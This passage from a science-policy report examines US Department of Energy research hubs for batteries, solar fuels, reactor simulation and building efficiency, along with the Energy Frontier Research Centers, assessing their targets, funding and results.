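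Its results were correspondingly more scientific. Earlier calcium cells had worked poorly, at high temperatures and below 2.6 volts. A new electrolyte from the hub let them charge and discharge stably at room temperature and 3.2 volts. New membranes helped certain flow batteries keep 2.4 times as much of their capacity over 1,000 cycles. The hub published more papers in its second term than in its first, 560 in all, but recorded fewer inventions, 25 compared with 41.

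### Was the target a mistake?

The best argument for the target is that it gave the researchers a way to choose between battery designs. Without a required energy density for the whole pack, nobody would have had a strong reason to count the pumps and tanks in a lithium-oxygen battery, and chemists might have gone on for years improving a cell that could never suit a car. The hub's cost models were also useful to other researchers, who by 2023 had cited its 2014 study of flow batteries 677 times and its lithium-air study 487 times.

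It is also reasonable for a public research centre to avoid technology that industry is already improving. Battery makers were investing in lithium-ion anyway, and $24 million a year of public money would probably not have changed its price much. BloombergNEF attributed the latest fall in prices to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a move to cheaper materials, none of which comes from a research hub.

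The case against the target is that the hub missed it for reasons its leaders could have foreseen. By Crabtree's own account, lithium-ion took about two decades to get from concept to market, so a five-year deadline for something better, which matched the length of the award, was never realistic. The hub also measured itself against the lithium-ion battery of 2012, although buyers would compare its prototype with the lithium-ion battery of 2018. Compared with the 2018 battery, a new battery at $100 per kWh would have been about 45 percent cheaper, not 80 percent.

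I think it was fair to ask a research centre to improve energy density, which depends largely on chemistry, though a factor of five was too much to ask in five years. Cost depends heavily on factories, which the hub did not control. Trahey and colleagues attribute much of the fall in lithium-ion prices to long experience of making the batteries in ever larger amounts, and they expect new kinds of battery to cost more to make at first.

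When the hub closed, Venkat Srinivasan, who had become director after Crabtree died in January 2023, defended it by pointing to its wider effects. He counted more than 1,000 papers, 66 inventions, over 350 young researchers trained, and more than $900 million in later funding for research that had begun there, which he called "a remarkable return on investment". But later funding doesn't show what the research will produce, and only a little over $55 million of it came from industry and the department's applied offices. The papers and the training are better evidence of value, though nobody knows how much of this the department would have got by dividing the same $240 million among many smaller groups. Srinivasan wrote that the hub model "remains an experiment".

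### The two hubs that followed

The department did not renew JCESR again. It opened the topic to new applicants in 2023, and in July it expected to make two or three awards. JCESR's researchers had until December to finish their projects and publish. The department announced the winners on 3 September 2024, so the country had no working battery hub for at least eight months.

The Energy Storage Research Alliance (ESRA), led by Argonne and directed by Shirley Meng of the University of Chicago and Argonne, can receive up to $62.5 million over up to five years, about half of JCESR's budget per year. According to Berkeley Lab's *New National Energy Storage Hub Will Enable Transformative Battery Advancements* (2024), ESRA aims to develop the science for high-energy batteries that never catch fire, last for decades, can store energy for days and use cheap, abundant materials. The announcement gives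 no figures for energy or price and no deadline. JCESR plainly missed its target, but without such figures reviewers will find it harder to tell whether ESRA has succeeded or failed.

The Aqueous Battery Consortium, led by Stanford University, studies batteries with water-based electrolytes. Water is cheap and, unlike the organic liquids in lithium-ion batteries, doesn't burn. But it limits a cell's voltage and therefore the energy the cell can hold, so this approach suits the grid better than cars. The consortium can receive as much money as ESRA.

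Both hubs were still running in 2026. Lithium-ion batteries will probably get cheaper again while they work, since BloombergNEF expects pack prices to fall in 2027, according to TGRT Haber.

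## What did the fuels-from-sunlight hubs achieve?

Researchers at the fuels-from-sunlight hubs can build devices that make hydrogen from sunlight and water far more efficiently than plants store solar energy, but nobody yet sells fuel from such a device. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran the first hub, the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis (JCAP), from 2010 to 2020. Unlike the battery hub, JCAP met the only numerical requirement in its target. Its researchers then turned to the harder problem of making fuel from carbon dioxide, which two successor hubs are still working on.

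### What a solar-fuel device has to do

A plant uses sunlight to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar. Artificial photosynthesis imitates this with manufactured materials and ends in a fuel such as hydrogen or methanol. The device has to do five things:

1. It must absorb light. Sunlight frees electrons in a semiconductor and leaves positive charges behind. Splitting water takes at least 1.23 volts, and usually more than 1.6 in practice. A single silicon cell supplies about 0.7, so designers often stack two different light absorbers.
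2. It must split water. At one surface, the positive charges pull electrons out of water, which leaves oxygen gas and protons (hydrogen ions). Each oxygen molecule costs four electrons, and the reaction is slow without a catalyst.
3. It must make the fuel. At the other surface, two electrons and two protons make a molecule of hydrogen. For a fuel that contains carbon, the electrons and protons have to go into carbon dioxide instead, which chemists call reducing it. Methanol takes six of each. The reaction can stop early, at carbon monoxide, or the electrons can simply make hydrogen, so the catalyst has to be selective.
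4. It must keep the products apart, because hydrogen and oxygen together can explode. A membrane between the two surfaces has to block the gases but let ions through, or the current stops.
5. It must survive. The liquid in the device corrodes silicon and most other good light absorbers.

A part that works well alone can make the whole device work worse. For example, cheap metal catalysts for the oxygen reaction work best in an alkaline liquid, but carbon dioxide reacts with such a liquid to form carbonate and then can't become fuel. A thick layer of catalyst speeds up the reaction but can also shade the light absorber. The same current runs through the whole device, so the slowest part limits all the others.

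By 2010 Dan Nocera, a chemist at MIT, had found a cheap catalyst for the oxygen reaction, and other groups were working separately on light absorbers and membranes. Progress had been incremental and had not led to a practical way of making fuel, according to MIT Technology Review. One argument for a hub was that it could put all these specialists to work on one device. Atwater (2015), then JCAP's director, also argued in *Congressional Testimony* that there was no solar fuels industry, partly because basic scientific problems were unsolved, and that a hub could solve them faster than the department's other programs.

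### What JCAP promised

The department chose the Caltech team in July 2010 after a peer-reviewed competition, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Caltech-led Team Gets Up to $122 Million for Energy Innovation Hub*. Congress had put the money under the energy efficiency office, but the Office of Science ran the competition and oversaw the hub. The partners included the SLAC accelerator laboratory, Stanford University and four University of California campuses. Most of the researchers worked at Caltech or at a site near Berkeley Lab. The Kavli Nanoscience Institute's *Energy Innovation Hub* (2010) names the chemist Nathan Lewis as the first director and the applied physicist Harry Atwater as a member of the leadership team.

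The department's official goal was "an integrated solar-energy-to-chemical-fuel conversion system", and it also wanted JCAP to turn discoveries into transportation fuels and other commercial products (Mueller, 2010, *UC San Diego Collaborates in "Sunlight-to-Fuels" Energy Innovation Hub*). JCAP's leaders hoped to take the technology from the laboratory bench to a scale that companies could commercialize, according to the Clean Energy Authority's *California team awarded $122 million for solar project*. President Obama mentioned the work in his 2011 State of the Union address as an example of the Apollo projects of the time.

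Atwater told Congress that JCAP's main goal for its first five years was a scalable device at least ten times as efficient as natural photosynthesis. Crops typically store about 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches them, or less, so the target was roughly 10 percent. The mission statement also called for devices that were "manufacturable" and worked "robustly", but it specified no price or lifetime. The battery hub, by contrast, had set a target price for a finished pack. JCAP could meet its efficiency target with a device that was too expensive or too short-lived to use.

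### What JCAP built

Researchers measure a water-splitting device by its solar-to-hydrogen efficiency, the share of sunlight's energy that ends up in hydrogen. Full sunlight delivers about 100 milliwatts to each square centimetre, and each milliamp of current stores 1.23 milliwatts as hydrogen, so a device reaches 10 percent when about 8 milliamps flow through each square centimetre.

In 2015, JCAP researchers at Caltech reported a device that reached 10 percent efficiency and ran for more than 40 hours. That June, Atwater told Congress that the hub's prototypes had achieved the tenfold goal. By the time JCAP closed, its scientists had raised the efficiency record from less than 1 percent to 19 percent, according to Caltech. These are excellent laboratory results, but 40 hours is a very early step towards a product, since a site with five hours of full sun a day gets about 18,000 hours in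 ten years. The best devices also used gallium-based semiconductors, like those on satellites, which cost far more than silicon.

Some of the hub's most useful work was on individual components. One group found a way to coat semiconductors so that they did not corrode, which let researchers consider many materials they would otherwise have ruled out. Another set up a laboratory to test catalysts from many sources under the same conditions, so chemists could compare them fairly.

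JCAP also automated the search for catalysts. In 2010, Atwater said he wanted to choose from millions of candidates instead of a few dozen. This needed machines because a single set of four metals has 1,771 possible mixtures if the share of each varies in steps of 5 percent.

Atwater described how this worked in the spring of 2013. Members of the catalysis project suggested that films of four elements might work better than known catalysts. The screening team made inks of the ingredients, laid out many mixtures on plates and tested them. Researchers then made larger samples of the best mixtures, compared them with known catalysts, and made them again by a different method for a trial in a prototype. The work took less than twelve weeks and produced a new family of durable metal oxide catalysts for the oxygen reaction.

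This is good evidence for the hub model, because the idea, the screening and the prototype came from different projects. But even inside a hub, specialists needed someone to make them work together. JCAP had eight parallel projects, and in 2013, three years into the award, its leaders added teams that cut across them, each typically led by two early-career scientists.

By June 2015, JCAP had published more than 200 papers, recorded 36 inventions and filed 26 patent applications.

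### The 2015 renewal

The department renewed JCAP for five more years from 30 September 2015, with $75 million, down from the original $122 million. The Association of American Universities' *DOE AAU Budget Table* shows yearly funding falling from $24.2 million to $15.0 million. JCAP's *Who we are* describes the hydrogen phase as complete and the new phase as research on turning carbon dioxide into fuel.

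The department said it wanted liquid transportation fuels. It acknowledged considerable scientific challenges but expected JCAP to make good use of the screening and measurement tools from its first term, according to the announcement Berkeley Lab published. Caltech's *JCAP receives 75M from DOE* quotes Lynn Orr, the under secretary for science and energy, calling the work a "potentially revolutionary technology" that could put the country on the path to a low-carbon economy. Atwater gave a more scientific reason, noting in Caltech's *JCAP Receives a 5-Year, $75M Funding Renewal* that carbon dioxide reduction is at the core of natural photosynthesis. He also told Congress that a complete device for making carbon-based fuels "remains a grand challenge".

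The new plan was to develop catalysts that worked at mild temperatures and pressures, with carbon dioxide at anywhere from the level in ordinary air (400 parts per million) to a full atmosphere. The product had to contain at least as much energy as methanol. Prototype components had to be more efficient than natural photosynthesis and about as selective.

The efficiency standard dropped from ten times better than plants to simply better than plants, while the chemistry became much harder. The purpose of the prototypes changed too. In 2010 the department had expected JCAP to turn its discoveries into commercial products. Under the renewal, JCAP would use its test results to "determine the practicality" of solar-fuel systems, which was still unknown after five years and about $100 million.

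### Two hubs in place of one

When JCAP's second term ended in 2020, the department announced $100 million for two successors. The table shows how the money and aims changed.

| Term | Hub | Money | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | JCAP | Up to $122 million | A solar-fuel device ten times as efficient as plants, starting with hydrogen |
| 2015–2020 | JCAP | $75 million | Catalysts and components that turn carbon dioxide into fuel |
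| 2020–2025 | Liquid Sunlight Alliance (LiSA) | About $60 million | Liquid fuels, with all the steps designed together |
| 2020–2025 | Center for Hybrid Approaches in Solar Energy to Liquid Fuels (CHASE) | $40 million | Liquid fuels from semiconductors that carry molecular catalysts |

After the split, total yearly funding for the topic rose by a third, from $15 million to about $20 million. But each hub got less than JCAP had in its second term; LiSA got about $12 million a year and CHASE $8 million.

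Atwater leads LiSA, which joined Caltech with Berkeley Lab, SLAC and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. LiSA plans the steps from sunlight to fuel together instead of perfecting each alone, an approach it calls co-design. Its researchers want to give each reaction its own small chemical environment and couple these environments, as living cells do. That could avoid conflicts like the one between alkaline liquids and carbon dioxide.

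CHASE, led by the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, attaches single-molecule catalysts to a semiconductor. Chemists can adjust these molecules precisely, but they tend to come loose or break down. The hub started with more than 35 investigators at six institutions, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Department of Energy funds milestone North Carolina-led initiative*.

The department probably made two awards because it wanted to pursue both approaches. Molecular catalysis had been one of JCAP's eight projects, but the renewal plan that Atwater described in 2015 concentrated on solid catalysts. A director with $15 million a year has to favour some approaches over others, and a second hub under a different director could pursue approaches the first left out. North Carolina was also well prepared, since it already had an EFRC on solar fuels that had worked with JCAP.

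Researchers at the Liquid Sunlight Alliance (LiSA) have built a device that turns carbon dioxide into liquid fuel in two steps, one driven by light in a liquid and the other by the sun's heat. People from Caltech, Berkeley Lab and SLAC assembled it, according to LiSA's *LiSA Researchers at the Renewable Energy*. Scientists at SLAC and Berkeley Lab have also used X-rays to study how copper behaves in light-driven catalysts. LiSA's *LiSA welcomes five new co-PIs* reports that two of its researchers, Atwater and CX Xiang, founded Captura, a company that won an XPRIZE award.

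By its fourth year, CHASE had developed three ways to turn sunlight, water and carbon dioxide into methanol, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *CHASE solar hub pioneers liquid fuel conversion*. In 2025 its chemists reported a chemical "glue" that holds a catalyst on submerged silicon while letting electricity flow between them. Under artificial sunlight, the coated silicon turned carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide with 23 percent efficiency, according to UNC Chemistry's *Elements of Research Fall 2025* (2025). That figure is for one electrode, so it can't be compared with JCAP's 19 percent, which covers the whole path from sunlight to hydrogen. Carbon monoxide is a gas that takes only two electrons to make, and it has to be converted further to become a liquid fuel. The team still has to fit more catalyst on the surface, try catalysts that make richer products and scale up the process.

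Both hubs' first terms ended in 2025, and the Department of Energy renewed both after outside experts reviewed their proposals. The hubs still do basic research on making fuel from only light, water and carbon dioxide, but the department now also emphasizes catalysts that use fewer rare earths and other critical materials, and more use of AI and laboratory automation. LiSA grew from five institutions in 2024 to six by 2026.

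The department's 2027 budget request would keep the two hubs' funding unchanged but cut its separate research on photochemistry and biochemistry, which includes solar fuels, from $86.0 million to $30.8 million. If Congress agreed, many of the smaller groups working on related chemistry would lose their funding.

### Did the department retreat, or choose the harder problem?

There is evidence that the department scaled back because JCAP had fallen short. The department expected commercial products in 2010 and now funds basic chemistry. The Department of Energy's *FY 2016 Congressional Budget* acknowledged that no fuel from artificial photosynthesis was commercially available, and JCAP's second award was 39 percent smaller than its first. LiSA, like the later battery hub ESRA, began without a published performance target, price or date for a prototype.

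But the budget cut doesn't fit this explanation very well. JCAP's funding dropped to $15 million for fiscal 2015 while the department was still reviewing the hub for renewal, so the review's outcome can't have caused the cut. The closure in 2020 doesn't show that JCAP had failed, either. The 2009 plan for the hubs allowed a third term only in extremely rare cases, and by early 2015 the department was considering JCAP only for a final term of at most five years.

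The turn to carbon dioxide followed JCAP's original mission, in which hydrogen was the easier half. JCAP met its efficiency target for hydrogen, and further gains would have had limited commercial value because a simpler system can do the same job. A 20 percent efficient solar panel wired to a 70 percent efficient electrolyzer (a machine that splits water with electricity) stores 14 percent of the sunlight's energy in hydrogen. The owner can buy both machines today, keep the panel dry and replace either one when it wears out. JCAP's record device was more efficient, but the simpler system weakens the original case for a hub because it makes hydrogen without combining all the parts in one device.

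A panel can also power the reduction of carbon dioxide in a separate machine. Whether the final design is one device or two, it needs a catalyst that makes mostly one liquid fuel and lasts for years. Nobody has a good enough one, so the department was sensible to move the money to that problem. It is less clear whether the work still needs a hub, since EFRCs such as North Carolina's were already studying the chemistry of solar fuels on a few million dollars a year.

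## Why did the reactor simulation hub and the building-efficiency hub fare so differently?

The department chose its first three hubs in 2010, all on the same terms. They were JCAP, the Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL), led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and a hub for energy-efficient buildings in Philadelphia, led by Pennsylvania State University. CASL won a second term, spent $232 million in ten years and produced software that nuclear companies use. The buildings hub lost more than half its yearly funding in 2014 and never got a second term. In a June 2013 report, the same Senate committee had praised CASL and ordered the department to close the buildings hub.

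### What the reactor hub built

A light water reactor heats ordinary water with thousands of fuel rods, which are thin metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. Engineers have simulated reactors since the 1960s, but usually with separate programs for the neutrons, the water and the fuel. They make up for what each program leaves out with cautious assumptions, so plants run further below their limits than they may need to. CASL's software, the Virtual Environment for Reactor Applications (VERA), links the calculations for every rod in the core:

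1. One program follows the neutrons and calculates how much power each rod produces, while another tracks how the fuel's composition changes as it burns.
2. A third calculates the temperature and density of the water around the rods. The neutron program needs these figures because water slows neutrons down, and hot, thin water does it less well.
3. A fuel program calculates how the pellets swell, crack and press against their tubes.
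4. A chemistry program calculates how mineral deposits, known as crud, build up on the rods.

Crud shows why the programs have to be linked. Operators control the reaction by dissolving boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the water. Crud grows where water boils on the hottest rods, and boron collects in it. Power then drops there and rises elsewhere in the core, which changes where the water boils and where more crud will grow. The operator may have to reduce the plant's output.

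Much of CASL's contribution was to improve existing programs and make them work together. Its water program, for example, is a modernized version of one that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed in the early 1980s, according to the hub's final report, CASL (2020).

The work centred on a list of "challenge problems", six in its final version, that limited how cheaply or how hard companies could run their reactors.

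| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Crud | Deposits shift the core's power or corrode the rods |
| Pellet-clad interaction | Pellets press on their tube, especially when power changes quickly, and can crack it |
| Grid-to-rod fretting | Flowing water shakes the rods against their supports until the metal wears |
| Departure from nucleate boiling | Steam covers part of a rod, so heat can't escape and the surface suddenly gets much hotter |
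| Reactivity insertion accident | Power surges, for example when a control rod shoots out of the core |
| Loss-of-coolant accident | Cooling water escapes and the overheated tubes swell and burst |

The first list of problems also included the bending of fuel assemblies and the condition of the reactor vessel. Kothe, then the hub's director, presented it in *CASL*, a 2011 talk. He matched each problem to one of three things plant owners wanted: more power, more energy from the same fuel, or a longer life for the plant.

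An Industry Council of utilities, fuel makers and engineering firms met twice a year and pressed the hub to make software that was "used and useful". Most members got no money from CASL, so they had little financial reason to approve of work they didn't need. When the hub surveyed them in 2018, they were most interested in crud, neutron doses outside the core, and using VERA to check their own methods. Few cared about two of the six problems, reactivity accidents and loss-of-coolant accidents, but interest grew within two years as utilities began to want fuel that could stay in the reactor longer.

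### How the hub tested its predictions

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a founding partner, supplied data from its Watts Bar plant. The hub devised nine test problems, from a single fuel rod to a whole core as its fuel is used up, and compared VERA's results with those of other programs and with measurements from Watts Bar Unit 1. CASL's *VERA Core Physics Benchmark Problem Results* (2017) covers the series. In July 2013 the hub announced its first full-scale simulation of an operating reactor, according to Oak Ridge Today's *CASL milestone validates reactor model using TVA data* (2013). The Senate committee had praised the hub's "virtual model" two weeks earlier, so the praise can't have depended on this result.

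Predicting how a reactor will behave before it starts is a harder test, since nobody can adjust the software to fit the answer. The hub made such predictions in 2016 for Watts Bar Unit 2, the first new nuclear plant to enter service in the United States in over two decades (Godfrey and Franceschini). It also made them for four new Westinghouse AP1000 reactors in China, which started between June 2018 and January 2019. One test there was how much boron the water would need for the chain reaction to just sustain itself before the reactor produced power. Because the four cores were identical, the hub's software, VERA, gave one prediction for all of them, which was off by 6 to 14 parts per million. The measurements themselves differed by 20 parts per million, so the error was no larger than the differences between supposedly identical reactors.

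By 2020 the hub had used its software, VERA, to simulate 170 fuel cycles (the periods between refuellings) at 28 reactors. Westinghouse compared VERA with real measurements from 27 cycles at 11 plants and found generally very good agreement, though as a founding partner it had an interest in the result. VERA also helped to explain old failures. It indicated that a defect such as a chipped pellet was a likelier cause of fuel damage at Watts Bar Unit 1 than pellets pressing on their tubes, which engineers had blamed.

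The hub had less success where data were scarce. Few measurements of crud exist from inside working reactors, and many vulnerable plants have operated so cautiously that they have had no recent power shifts to study. Boiling water reactors, which make up about a third of the American fleet, are harder to simulate because much of the water in the core turns to steam. CASL had not finished adapting VERA to them when it closed.

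### Who uses the software

The department renewed CASL in 2015 for five years. The hub was to finish its tools for pressurized water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling, and extend them to boiling water reactors and small modular reactors. In its last years it moved from research to getting companies to use its VERA software, which it put through the quality audits the nuclear industry expects. In 2019 it issued the first commercial licence, to the Electric Power Research Institute, another founding partner.

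When the hub closed in September 2020, it had issued six commercial licences and 397 individual research licences, and eleven more commercial licences were pending. The VERA Users Group had 68 members from 23 organizations, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which approves reactor designs and fuels. The department gave the group $3 million to start and expected members' fees to support it within several years. Another of the department's simulation programs took over the research. According to *VERA Solution to the Watts Bar Benchmark Problem*, by Palmtag, Al-Dawood and Godfrey, the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has been developing a standard test problem from the hub's Watts Bar models.

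Companies had been slower to make VERA part of their safety cases. CASL's managers acknowledged that getting the NRC to approve the software for accident analysis would be too expensive for existing fuels unless it brought enough savings. They estimated that solving the challenge problems could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to companies, but they were not measuring actual savings. The evidence that CASL built a good product is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the product has repaid its cost.

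### A buildings hub with a region to develop

The buildings hub had two purposes from the start. In December 2009 the Department of Energy said the hub should develop efficient components, systems and computer models for buildings, mainly to cut the energy used for heating and cooling. The department also made it the centre of a regional innovation cluster, a plan to build up an industry in one area with coordinated grants from other federal agencies. Neither JCAP nor CASL had this second purpose.

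The Energy Efficient Buildings Hub was first called the Greater Philadelphia Innovation Cluster. Laurie Actman, later its deputy director, explained in the Science Center's *EEB Hub* that the original name came from the application, and that the partners changed it because efficient buildings were their "true focus". The 27 partners included universities, companies and economic development organizations. They worked at the Navy Yard, a former naval base that Philadelphia was redeveloping, and state and city officials often credited the hub with helping to revive the site.

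The building-efficiency hub's main target was to cut the energy used by commercial buildings by 20 percent by 2020. The Department of Energy (2012) gave a different target, to halve the energy used by all American buildings within 20 years, though it attributes this target to JCAP, apparently by mistake. Both targets depended on thousands of owners choosing to spend money on their buildings, and both deadlines fell well after the five-year award would end.

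The Energy Efficient Buildings Hub (2013) divided the work into five objectives, seven deliverables, ten tasks and 38 subtasks, and set milestones for the subtasks. Its organization chart had an executive director, a director, a deputy director, an advisory board, an executive board, an operating committee, and subcommittees for industry, universities and the workforce.

### The criticism and the cuts

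On 27 June 2013, the Senate committee that writes the department's spending bill recommended no money for the hub and directed the department to close it. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2014* (2013), the members wrote that after $80 million in appropriations, of which the hub had spent $55 million, they had seen "no measurable benefit". They gave several reasons:

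- The hub had never set key deliverables for its five years.
- It had put the Philadelphia economy ahead of a national program.
- The energy efficiency office was already doing most of the same work.
- An independent review team had found in 2012 that the hub was badly managed and had no measurable goals, and the department's attempts to fix this had failed.

The committee also blamed the department for weak early oversight, which it attributed partly to the number of federal agencies involved. In the same report it recommended $24.3 million for CASL and advised the department to apply that hub's lessons to any new ones. It refused to fund a proposed hub for electricity systems, a subject on Chu's original list, because the department had not made a strong case that the work needed a hub.

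Paul Hallacher, the buildings hub's director, rejected the criticism. "We have indeed met our milestones," he told Philadelphia's public broadcaster, WHYY, in *U.S. Senate committee moves to defund Philadelphia's Energy Efficient Buildings Hub*. He may have been right, since a team can finish 38 subtasks on time without producing anything that a senator or a building owner would notice. If the committee meant that the hub had no deliverables at all, it overstated its case. The hub had listed seven in April, though it may have written them only after the bad review.

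*The Department of Energy's Energy Innovation Hubs*, an audit published that September (2013) by the department's Office of Inspector General, was much more favorable. It raised no material concerns about the operations of the first three hubs and noted that all three reported meeting their goals on schedule. But it mostly tested whether the hubs and the department had followed the rules, not whether the goals were good ones. Its strongest criticisms were about spending on meals and missing paperwork. The buildings hub had spent $50,157 on meals and refreshments for meetings in 18 months, and CASL had spent $53,315 in 23 months.

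The buildings hub survived the committee's order, with support from Pennsylvania's Senator Bob Casey and Representative Chaka Fattah, but its yearly funding fell from about $25 million to about $10 million in 2014. The number of partners fell to 14. Actman blamed the cuts on "a lack of alignment" among the hub's former leaders, the department and Congress, according to Technical.ly's *After 50% cut in federal funding, what's next for Navy Yard building-tech* (2014). Martha Krebs, who had run the research office at the University of California, Davis, took over the hub.

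That April the hub became the Consortium for Building Energy Innovation (CBEI), with a new goal of halving energy use in existing buildings by 2030. Penn State described the change as a move from a regional cluster to a research and demonstration centre that would work closely with the department's buildings program. CBEI focused on small and medium-sized buildings. The initial award ended after five years, with no successor.

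### What the buildings hub left behind

CBEI's final report (2016) lists the hub's products over about twenty pages, including studies of how to retrofit ordinary commercial and apartment buildings and a description of the skills an energy auditor needs. According to KieranTimberlake's *Consortium for Building Energy Innovation*, the hub's headquarters was itself a demonstration project, a 35,000-square-foot retrofit of a former recreation centre at the Navy Yard, and Penn State kept the building after the hub closed.

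From 2012, the hub also set up test beds in real buildings to measure how well retrofits performed. By April 2015 the department had put $1.47 million into one such project and the partners had put in $77,000, about five cents for each federal dollar, according to slides by CBEI (2015).

One of the building-efficiency hub's findings raises doubts about its early plan. In 2012 the department said that one of the hub's first tasks was to pioneer data-intensive ways of designing and operating buildings, including advanced computer modelling. But by the end, according to Penn State's *Energy Efficiency Building Systems Regional Innovation Cluster Initiative*, the researchers had concluded that retrofitting a smaller commercial building is too small a job to justify the cost of several sophisticated design and modelling tools. That finding is useful, but it falls far short of a 20 percent cut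 in energy use.

### Which causes does the evidence support?

The two hubs had the same award terms, and auditors found that the department had selected both by rigorous merit review, so neither factor explains why they fared differently. CASL succeeded with three directors in ten years and with ten founding partners and forty others, including Penn State, so neither a change of leader nor a large membership by itself makes a hub fail. Proximity doesn't explain the difference either, because CASL worked largely through a virtual office, while many of the buildings hub's partners were in one city. A university can also lead a hub successfully, since JCAP won a second term under Caltech.

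The best-supported explanation for the difference is the number of purposes each hub had. The department wrote the regional task into the buildings hub's plan, the Senate committee objected to its effects, and Penn State removed it in the 2014 reorganization. CASL also had a second task, educating students and engineers, but this took only about 2 percent of its money and trained people to use its product. The regional task brought the buildings hub local allies, who may have helped it survive 2013. It is clearer that the task angered Congress than that it made the research worse.

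CASL also fared better because its staff could finish their product, the VERA simulation software, even if no utility ever bought it. The buildings hub could not reach its target through its own work, just as the battery hub could not control the price of a mass-produced battery. The buildings hub could have been given a product its team could finish. The department's 2009 plan mentioned better refrigeration cycles and heavily instrumented buildings, which a team could have built and tested within five years.

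CASL's own work gives some support to the idea that having **a measurable test** mattered. The same managers made faster progress on pressurized water reactors, for which they had plenty of plant data, than on crud or boiling water reactors, for which they had less. Boiling water reactors are also harder to model, so lack of data doesn't fully explain the difference. The buildings hub could measure the savings from a single retrofit, but no set of test buildings could have shown reviewers in 2013 whether the country would use less energy in 2020.

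The effects of **a defined customer and an industry able to adopt the result** are hard to separate in this comparison. CASL's founders included a utility, a reactor maker and the industry's research institute, all with engineers who could run and judge the software. Even so, issuing a commercial licence took nine years. The buildings hub tried to serve owners, contractors, equipment vendors, utilities and others, many of whom had neither the staff nor the budget for what it first set out to develop. These differences probably mattered a great deal, but they came largely with the topics, which the department had chosen.

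Management probably contributed, but the evidence is mostly secondhand, since the Senate committee was summarizing the 2012 review. CASL's director had full authority over its work, and the hub tracked spending and milestones every month. But it is easier to set good milestones for a piece of software than for changing how a whole country uses energy, so some of what looked like bad management may have resulted from a bad goal. Different offices also oversaw the two hubs. Ernest Moniz, who chaired CASL's board for its first two years, was Energy Secretary when the department renewed the hub, although there is no evidence that he influenced the decision.

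With only two hubs and at least six causes that all favoured CASL, nobody can say how much each cause mattered or whether fixing any one would have saved the buildings hub. The 2014 reorganization gave that hub a single purpose, a narrower set of customers and a new leader, but it was a poor test of those changes because the department cut the hub's funding at the same time and the hub had less than two years left to show results.

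## What did the Energy Frontier Research Centers do differently?

The department chose one topic and one team for each hub and was usually committed to both for about five years. For the Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRCs), it selected several dozen smaller centres at once and has reopened the selection every few years since. Of the 107 centres it started between 2009 and 2024, 64 had ended by the close of 2024. None of the first 46 is still running.

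### How the department chose the topics

Basic Energy Sciences started by asking researchers what they did not yet understand. Over five years it held 12 workshops with 1,500 participants from universities, industry and the national laboratories, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force Report to Support the Evaluation of New Funding Constructs* (2014). The experts at each workshop wrote a report on one subject, such as catalysis or energy storage, that listed the most important directions for basic research. Applicants then had to propose work that followed these directions and addressed one of five "grand challenges", broad questions about controlling matter and energy that the programme's advisory committee had published in 2007.

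Scientists had argued about a topic before the department funded it, whereas the hub topics came from the Energy Secretary. The task force wanted the department to consult researchers better before choosing subjects for its larger centres. A weakness of the workshops is that the people who know enough to write the reports are often the people who will apply for the money.

The Secretary still has some influence over the topics. In July 2019 the department planned to include the links between energy and water in its next call for proposals, partly because water was a priority for Rick Perry, then the Secretary. Lewis-Burke Associates, a Washington lobbying firm that works for universities, reported the plan in its *Agency Update* (2019). The competition that followed included a topic on turning waste plastic into more valuable materials but none on water.

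### What a centre could do with a few million dollars

The first 46 centres had about 850 senior researchers, or about 18 each, and roughly 2,000 students, postdoctoral researchers and technical staff. Universities led 31 of the centres, national laboratories led 12, nonprofit organizations led two and General Electric led one, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Fact Sheet Energy Frontier Research Centers* (2014). General Electric's centre ended in 2014, and no company has led one since.

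The department was spending $155 million a year on the centers, or about $180,000 for each senior researcher, little more than an ordinary research grant. Unlike with ordinary grants, one director could move the money between researchers as the work changed, and a chemist, a physicist and someone who ran simulations could plan their experiments together.

### Seven rounds and an eighth under way

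Applicants had from April to October 2008 to write first-round proposals, and the White House announced the $777 million programme in April 2009, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Energy Frontier Research Centers*. The economic stimulus law that Congress passed that year provided $277 million of this money.

| Round | Planned money | New centres | Four-year renewals | Two-year extensions | Subjects |
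|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $777 million | 46 | – | – | Broad |
| 2014 | $400 million | 10 | 22 | – | Broad |
| 2016 | $40 million | 4 | – | – | Nuclear cleanup |
| 2018 | $380 million | 22 | 9 | 11 | Broad, with six priority areas |
| 2020 | $100 million | 6 | 2 | 2 | Nuclear cleanup, microelectronics, plastics, quantum information |
| 2022 | $420 million | 16 | 17 | 10 | Clean energy, manufacturing, microelectronics, plastics, carbon dioxide, quantum information |
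| 2024 | $118 million | 3 | 5 | 2 | Manufacturing of polymers, microelectronics and quantum devices; nuclear waste |
| 2026 | Up to $352 million | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Ten topics, including critical minerals, nuclear energy and AI for materials and chemistry |

The figures up to 2022 come from the DOE Office of Science, and those for 2024 from the department's announcement on Newswise.

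Outside scientists review the proposals, and existing centres have to compete with newcomers. In 2014 the department chose 32 centres from more than 200 proposals, judging the existing ones on both their achievements and their plans, according to EnergyTrend (2014). In 2018 about 250 teams sent short pre-proposals. The department invited 100 of them to write full proposals and funded 42, or 17 percent of the original teams. Eleven of the 42 awards were two-year extensions for centres to finish their work, worth about $2 million each over the two years, so about one team in eight won a full award.

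The department first planned to hold one large competition every four or five years. By 2014 it wanted one every two years. Lewis-Burke Associates reported that the department hoped this would bring in fresh ideas and let it respond faster to new instruments and changing priorities. It has held a competition in every even-numbered year since, some covering only a few subjects.

The 2026 competition will be hard for existing centres. The four-year awards that 33 centres won in 2022 all end this year, and the call's $88 million a year would pay for about 22 centres of average size. Even if no newcomer won, about a third of the 33 would lose their full funding. Full applications were due by 1 July, according to Sweetspot (2026), a website that tracks federal funding notices. By early October the department had not announced any winners.

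### How many of the first 46 centres survived

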